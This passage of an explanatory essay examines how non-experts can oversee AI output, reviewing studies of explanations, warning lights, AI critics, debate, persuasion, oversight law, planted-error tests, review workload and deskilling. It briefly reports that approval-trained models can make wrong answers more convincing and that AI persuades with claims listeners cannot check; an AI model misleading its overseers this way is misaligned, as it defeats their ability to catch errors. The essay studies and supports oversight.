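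In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. More careful reviewers would have helped in some of these cases, but a defendant's lawyer could have read all the evidence against her without finding the fault, because the file did not include the records that would have revealed it.

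## Can explanations or other AI systems make up for missing expertise?

The director could ask the AI system to explain how it got the 12%, or ask a second system to look for mistakes. Either would take minutes and cost far less than hiring a statistician. Researchers in scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided, have tested several such aids, some of them only on professionals.

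| Aid | Who took part in the main test? | Did they lack the expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations in different formats | 101 radiologists | No |
| Warning lights | 72 physicians | No |
| Lists of flaws written by AI | AI models, with a few experts for comparison | Not tested on laypeople |
| Conversation with the model | Non-specialists | Yes, on many questions |
| Suggested lines of research | 106 freelancers | Yes |
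| Debate between two models | Members of the public | Yes |

### Explanations

A reviewer who sees the reasons for an answer can compare them with what she knows and reject the answer if a step looks wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this on American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

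| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

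The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right. The 95% confidence interval for the step-by-step gain is 5.3 to 19.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasons helped the radiologists tell good advice from bad. That fits the comparison with the list of five, which may have seemed to them to cover every possibility. It fits the comparison with the bare answer less well, because when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice about as often as the bare answer (30.4% against 30.6%).

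The step-by-step advice was also right more often, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for the bare answer and 13 for the first item on the list. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step format. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases in which the AI made more of a difference.

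Mistakes in the step-by-step explanation did not seem to make the radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis. They followed it 94.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. These were different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that the radiologists were checking each step.

A fluent explanation can also raise trust in a wrong answer. When a language model explains a mistaken diagnosis, it usually argues for that diagnosis, so the reader sees a coherent case whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The explanation may not even describe how the model reached its answer. The AI system could tell the housing director that tenants forget when rent is due and that a text message reminds them. That is a good reason to expect reminders to work, but it is not evidence that they caused the 12% gap.

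The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, although the formats affected their accuracy differently. An organisation that chose a format based on its reviewers' preferences could easily choose the wrong one.

### Warning lights

A reviewer can use a warning signal to decide which answers to doubt without having to follow the reasoning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had planted.

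Qazi and colleagues compared two groups of physicians who saw ChatGPT's recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings, and the average rating determined the light's colour. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

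If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors were associated with a 14-point lower average score. The cues may therefore recover about half the loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants.

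The interval is wide enough to include a benefit too small to matter much. Qazi and colleagues tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light together, so nobody can tell which one helped. They have not yet released the data. ClinicalTrialsFinder's copy of the registry entry lists 50 participants, fewer than the final 72, and a requirement of at least ten hours of training in using a language model.

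Testing with planted errors may also make the method look more effective than it is. If a researcher changes a correct recommendation into a wrong one, other models will probably detect the change, because they would have given the original answer. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the case may be hard for the other models for the same reason, and they may show a green light.

This is one of the more promising aids for the director, because a layperson can read a red light as easily as a physician can. But a physician who sees red can work through the case again, while the director could only postpone her decision and look for help. A mistaken green light might persuade her to do neither.

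### Checkers that share the same errors

How much a second checker adds depends on whether it catches the errors that the first one misses. Take two AI checkers that each detect 80% of errors and miss 20%. The share of errors that get past both is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first does)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors get past both. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, and the second checker adds nothing. Out of 1,000 errors, the reviewer would face 40, 100 or 200 that neither checker flagged.

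Checkers trained on similar data are probably nearer the bad end of this range. Three rounds of AI review, like those Steven Feldman described to the court in *Flycatcher*, may therefore be little better than one.

An organisation can measure how much two checkers' misses overlap by giving both the same 100 pieces of work with known errors. If each misses the errors in 20 pieces and four of those pieces are the same, the checkers behave as if independent. If 17 are the same, the organisation should look for a different second checker, such as a person or a program that recalculates the figures. Adding checkers also adds false alarms. Two independent checkers that each wrongly flag 5% of good work will together flag nearly 10% of it.

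### Critics that name the flaw

An AI critic describes what is wrong with an answer instead of only flagging it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long answers to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed which answers were sound and described the errors in the others. The researchers then tested whether AI models could tell that an answer was flawed and whether they could identify the flaw.

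A model can recognize that an answer is flawed without being able to identify the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at separating sound answers from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model found the first error in only 69% of the flawed answers. On medical answers, the best model identified 80% of the errors, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

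The hardest set consisted of arguments that gave the right verdict on whether a computer program worked, but for the wrong reason. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments and human experts in 26%. The experts often disagreed, so some of these cases may have been ambiguous.

A lay reviewer could lose a lot of time to a critic of this kind. Suppose one tells the director that the 12% is unreliable because the system rounded the rents. She has the rents corrected, the figure stays at 12%, and she concludes the problem is solved. The critic was right to object but gave her no reason to ask about mobile phones.

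Recchia and colleagues did not test whether critiques help laypeople, and newer models may well do better. A critique is probably most useful to the director when it makes a claim she can check herself. For example, if it says that the tenants who got reminders may already have owed less, she can compare the two groups' average debts in last quarter's ledger without knowing statistics.

### Asking the model questions

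To measure how much an aid helps non-experts, researchers need tasks with answers that somebody can verify. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching. The researchers chose tasks that experts can do but that neither unaided non-experts nor the current model can do reliably. Non-experts then worked with the model, and the researchers compared their answers with the correct ones.

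On two tasks, people who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people alone. One task used multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the other used questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

People could have achieved the multiple-choice result by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, so it may not show that they can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. If she guesses the other 60 from four options each, she gets about 15 right and scores 55. The model gets 70% right. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the rest, she scores 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82. She beats both her own score and the model's without catching any mistake on a question she could not answer herself. In a subject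 she knows nothing about, the same strategy would give her exactly the model's score.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and think that many participants used this strategy. People who got a multiple-choice question right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants had not talked to the model. But harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so this evidence is only suggestive. The strategy also does not explain the gain on the stories, where participants seldom knew the answers already.

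Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right, but people who used it got 69%. A second group, who also read a short AI-written argument for each answer, got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that particular answer.

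People with the extra guidance got 73% right and those without it got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted all of them without doing any research would have scored at least as well as the average in either group.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Participants gained less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but it seldom revealed the mistake. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the wrong answers were likely to point a layperson in the right direction.

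Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the reviewer would probably have missed one. Suppose she starts 75% confident in the answer, and her search would turn up nothing for every right answer and for 90% of wrong ones. Finding nothing should then raise her confidence only to about 77%.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple aids and that their results are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. They used a model from 2023, and a newer one would probably generate better research questions. But it would also make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones might be harder for a layperson to find in 20 minutes.

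### Debate between two models

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. A judge who could not find an error herself might recognise it once the opposing system had pointed it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, who did better when the debaters were more persuasive. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

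People also bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had judges with differing views assess claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Carro and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy less for these judges than for those in their own study, who started out less accurate.

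Carro and colleagues ran experiments in which 507 members of the public answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

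The debate gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. An organisation could accept those judgements and send the rest to an expert, although a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

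A participant who copied GPT-5.2's answers would have done far better than one who read the debate. The model, one of the weaker ones that Carro and colleagues used as judges, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate.

Supporters of debate can reply that it is meant for systems whose answers people cannot trust. The single adviser in this experiment argued for the false statement half the time, so copying its answers is no better than guessing. This reply is fair if the director fears that a system may mislead her, but if her system is honest and usually right, the better comparison is with an adviser that gives its own best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public study in which any oversight method, tested with human judges and a leading model, had beaten such an adviser. The experiment by Carro and colleagues does not test this, because their adviser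 did not choose its side.

Replacing the human judge with an AI one did not reliably help either. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic and let them discuss the debate in panels. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, panels of seven did no better than panels of three, and judges in the minority often adopted the majority's view whether or not their own was right. Discussion did improve panels of seven that mixed several models, but those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

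There are other reasons for caution. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, and each question had only two possible answers. Reviewing a long analysis is harder because the reviewer has to notice that there is a question to debate.

A debate might help the housing charity mainly by raising the right question. A model told to argue that the reminders achieved nothing might bring up how the two groups of tenants differed. The director could then check both groups' earlier arrears without having to decide which model argued better. This would help only if the model raised that objection, and it might also raise ten others that turn out to be irrelevant.

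### When the persuasive answer is wrong

Explanations and debates help only if good arguments persuade people more than bad ones do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 19,000 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In one experiment, elite competitive debaters and AI systems tried to change people's views on British policy through text conversations. The debaters included four world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

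AI also did better when real money was involved. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers who talked to people by text raised donations to Save the Children by 6.6% of a £1 bonus, while AI raised them by 21.3%.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

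The total number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were very poor at noticing false claims, and their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The participants were discussing policies, on which there is often no correct answer, and nobody had asked them to review anything. The study therefore does not show how often a reviewer would approve a wrong analysis. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after a conversation with AI to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that would help little if a director signed the contract the same afternoon.

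Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, because an error that persuades raters gets the same reward as a correct answer. A reviewer should therefore be wary of treating a long, satisfying explanation as a sign of quality. The director could ask the system for the three facts on which the 12% most depends and check those herself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that shorter messages made AI less persuasive, but did not test whether shorter messages help people spot mistakes.

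## What do the rules require, and what makes a review real?

The housing director still has to approve the spending herself, even if explanations or other AI systems help her. Few legal rules cover how she does that, because a reminder scheme is not a decision about a particular tenant. If the charity used AI to choose its tenants, data protection law would apply to how a person reviewed each refusal. The European Union has also written rules on who may oversee a high-risk system and what they must be able to do.

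### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the company that provides a high-risk system. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable reviewers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

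*Article 26* (European Commission) requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could probably meet the duty on automation bias with a warning and a short course, but planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

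These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and exam grading, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a more general duty, so organisations that previously had to ensure their staff were AI-literate now have to take measures to support AI literacy.

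Data protection law gives people extra protection from significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so regulators have to decide how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) set out the EU test, and Spain's regulator, the AEPD, repeats it in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

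Britain put a similar test into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and made it easier to automate significant decisions completely. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that for involvement to be meaningful, a person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

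Suppose an AI system recommends that the charity refuse a family a tenancy, and a housing officer confirms the refusal. If her review is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated, so the charity does not owe the family the special safeguards for automated decisions. These include a right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The charity therefore has a reason to call a cursory review meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

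Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that the ICO recommended giving reviewers information that the AI system does not consider, because otherwise they tend to rely on its output. This older advice suits reviewers who cannot check the method. In recruitment, the system could count years of experience while a person assesses skills that an application form cannot capture. The housing officer could phone the family's previous landlord. This is audit relocation, and it gives her an independent reason to disagree with the system. The call would not tell her whether the system scores families sensibly in general.

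### Do oversight duties protect anyone?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that most of the protection they promise is illusory. He cites evidence suggesting that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency or vendor can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

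Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The person making the final decision may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light led the operators to believe that a relief valve had closed, but it only showed that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

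Not everyone blamed for a machine's error is a moral crumple zone. The lawyers who filed invented citations could have looked up the cases, but the sub-postmasters could not see the Horizon records that might have cleared them. Before blaming a reviewer, an organisation should ask what she could have checked in the time she had and what would have happened if she had objected.

There is still a good case for keeping the duties, because reviewers do catch some errors, especially when they have information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect used an algorithm's risk scores, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it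 could require a supervisor's approval. The staff could draw on the call itself and other records, and were not trying to judge a statistical method from its output.

A legal duty also gives a reviewer some protection when she stops a system her employer would rather keep running. And the person affected needs someone with the power to correct an obvious mistake, such as a rent record belonging to another tenant with the same name.

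Much of the disagreement depends on what organisations would do if the duties disappeared. If they would stop using systems that nobody can oversee, Green is right that the duties do harm. If they would keep the systems and dismiss the reviewers, people would lose the little protection they have. The second outcome seems more likely, since reviewers cost money. But Green's demand for evidence doesn't require abolishing the duties. A regulator could keep them and also ask how many errors the reviewers catch.

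At present few organisations could answer. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that the literature often calls for human oversight without stating who reviews what, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule. Researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms but not measured them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe the same problem in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, an opinion piece without new data. They warn that an organisation can keep oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise anything.

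### Dividing up the work

Reviewers need to know what kind of review an organisation wants, because many will otherwise redo the whole job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 experienced graders in computer science and psychology. A language model had marked two exercises with 41 answers each, and the graders had 20 minutes to check its marking, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

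Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they could not finish and were saving no effort. "You still had to read everything," one complained. Some felt bored or useless. They had the expertise to check everything but not the time, so they faced the verification dilemma that Relins and Birks described.

On reflection, the graders preferred to concentrate on a subset of the answers. Some would look at unusual answers and those with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others would look at answers from students who had narrowly failed, because mistakes matter most there. When they designed their own software, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to grade them all. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.

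Faas and colleagues studied what the graders experienced and wanted, but did not measure how many errors each strategy catches. One participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about. A reviewer who checks only those will miss the errors the AI makes confidently, so she should also check some answers at random. Other participants wanted the AI to look or talk like a colleague. That might make the work more enjoyable for them, but Faas and colleagues note that it could increase bias.

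An organisation can avoid some of the confusion by giving different parts of the review to different people. The housing charity might divide the review like this.

| Reviewer | What they check | Which analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Housing officers | Records, and how the charity chose the tenants in each group | All |
| Director | Whether the analysis answers her question, and what a mistake would cost | All |
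| Outside statistician | The comparison and the method | Every analysis behind a large or irreversible decision, and a random fifth of the rest |

Inspecting a random fifth mainly measures quality. Suppose the charity commissions 100 minor analyses a year and ten have a serious flaw in the method. If the statistician inspects 20 at random and recognises every flaw, he has about a 90% chance of finding at least one, so the charity will probably learn that it has a problem. But on average he finds only two of the ten, and the other eight go undetected, so he should see every analysis on which something important depends.

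Kasneci and Kasneci propose a similar scale for AI agents. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's explicit confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. They also want reviewers to justify important decisions in their own words. A director who had to explain in writing why the two groups were alike before the reminders might notice that she could not. However, a reviewer in a hurry could still paste in the AI's explanation.

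### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A known-answer test shows whether the AI system gets a case right. An organisation can test whether reviewers would notice a wrong answer by planting errors in the work they review.

Airports already do this with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener raises the alarm, then tells her that the threat was artificial. Real bombs are too rare to provide a detection rate, so supervisors use the inserted images to measure one during ordinary shifts, when screeners are tired and the queue is long.

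Planted threats may also keep screeners alert, since people often miss things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers of a good AI system face the same problem, because its errors are rare too.

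An organisation can use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose it plants 100 errors in a year's work, and reviewers catch 60 of them along with 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real errors, and reviewers missed about 20.

Twenty planted errors are too few to tell a poor reviewer from a good one. If a reviewer catches 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Small organisations may have to combine the results of several reviewers to get enough data.

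Choosing which errors to plant is the harder problem. A misspelt name or a total that does not add up is easy to insert and find, so a team could score 95% on such errors and still miss every bad comparison. The organisation should copy errors that the system has made, including some of each important type. It should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

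Planted errors can also show which checks a lay reviewer should not do. If the director catches nine of ten missing records but none of ten unfair comparisons, the charity needs a statistician to inspect the comparisons, since a more careful director would probably not have done much better.

### Counting overrides, and whether they were right

Many organisations could already count how often reviewers override the AI system, but the count means little unless somebody also finds out who was right. In the following example, two reviewers each see 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and each overrides 80.

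| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 50 | 20 |
| Right outputs changed to wrong ones | 30 | 60 |
| Errors left after review | 80 | 140 |

Reviewers A and B both have an override rate of 8%. Reviewer A reduces the number of errors from 100 to 80, but Reviewer B raises it to 140, so the charity would do better without her review.

An organisation has to investigate some of the outputs that reviewers accepted, as well as those they overrode, to fill in such a table. Reviewer A accepted 920 outputs, of which 50 were wrong, so an expert who examined a random 100 of the 920 would find about five errors. Where the truth never comes out, as with families whom the charity turned away, the organisation has to rely on the expert's judgement, which may also be wrong.

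Managers should not turn the override rate into a target. A reviewer who knows that her manager takes few overrides as a sign of laziness can change a few harmless details each week. She may also stop objecting if every override requires a long form while acceptance takes one click.

### Limiting how much people have to review

None of these measures helps a reviewer who has too much to read. *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. If a housing officer has 20 hours a week and each case takes half an hour, she can review 40 cases. If the system sends her 100, she can review 40 properly and ignore the rest, or spend 12 minutes on each of the 100.

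Some evidence suggests that review quality falls when reviewers have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a surprisingly short time if the volume keeps growing. Suppose the workload grows by 30% a year and has just reached the limit. Doubling the staff postpones the next overload by

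ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload would delay an overload by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective. Reducing the annual rate from 30% to 15% would nearly double the time left before an overload.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping the amount of work that enters review. A patent office would score each application by things it can count, such as claims, pages and references, and admit applications until their total score reached the cap. Applicants who exceeded their share would have to wait, and the waiting time would be tied to their identity. The office could decide whether to admit an application without judging its content.

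In simulations, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. That figure depends on assumed growth rates, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if the cap's effect on the workload faded within about six years. Applicants might also learn to write short applications that are hard to assess. *Flow-by-Flow* presents the cap as a way to buy time, which seems fair.

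The proposal is meant for institutions that must accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and journals. An organisation that generates its own AI output can take the simpler option of producing no more than its staff can review. The housing charity could commission only four analyses a month because that is all its statistician has time to review.

A limit can cause harm by delaying work. Waiting a month for a careful reading of a scan may harm a patient more than having a tired radiologist read it today with help from AI. *Flow-by-Flow* answers a related objection by arguing that the total number of serious failures is what counts in fields where errors do great harm. But that total should include harm caused by waiting, which the paper's model leaves out. Limits are easiest to defend where delay does little harm and mistakes are hard to undo.

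### Keeping enough experts

All these arrangements need somebody who can still do the work without the machine. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an experienced operator who spends years watching an automated plant becomes an inexperienced one. She added that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have that skill.

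The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

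Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If three months of using AI really caused a fall of that size, any profession that relies on experts to check AI should worry.

The study cannot establish that using AI made the doctors less skilled. It was observational, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The doctors were also busier, with total colonoscopies rising from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it three months earlier. If the AI was helping, either a loss of skill outweighed that help or the patients or working conditions had changed.

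A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients unaided. In a later randomized experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how people learn a new skill rather than whether they lose an old one. They had 52 software developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a subsequent quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who could not.

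The developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score much better than those who let it write the code. But the developers chose how to use it, so the better scorers may simply have been more interested in learning. The study also covered only one session with an unfamiliar library, which is very different from a medical career.

The two studies point to two ways the supply of reviewers could shrink. Practising experts may lose skills they no longer use, and beginners may never acquire those skills. An organisation would take longer to notice the second problem, because it can rely on its senior staff for years before discovering that nobody can replace them.

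Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI and track each doctor's detection rate. Patients might reasonably object if the AI finds more adenomas, so it would be better to do much of the practice on recorded examinations. The charity's statistician could analyse one data set in ten from scratch before looking at the AI's answer. The charity would have to pay for the extra hours, but it would get an independent second analysis each time.
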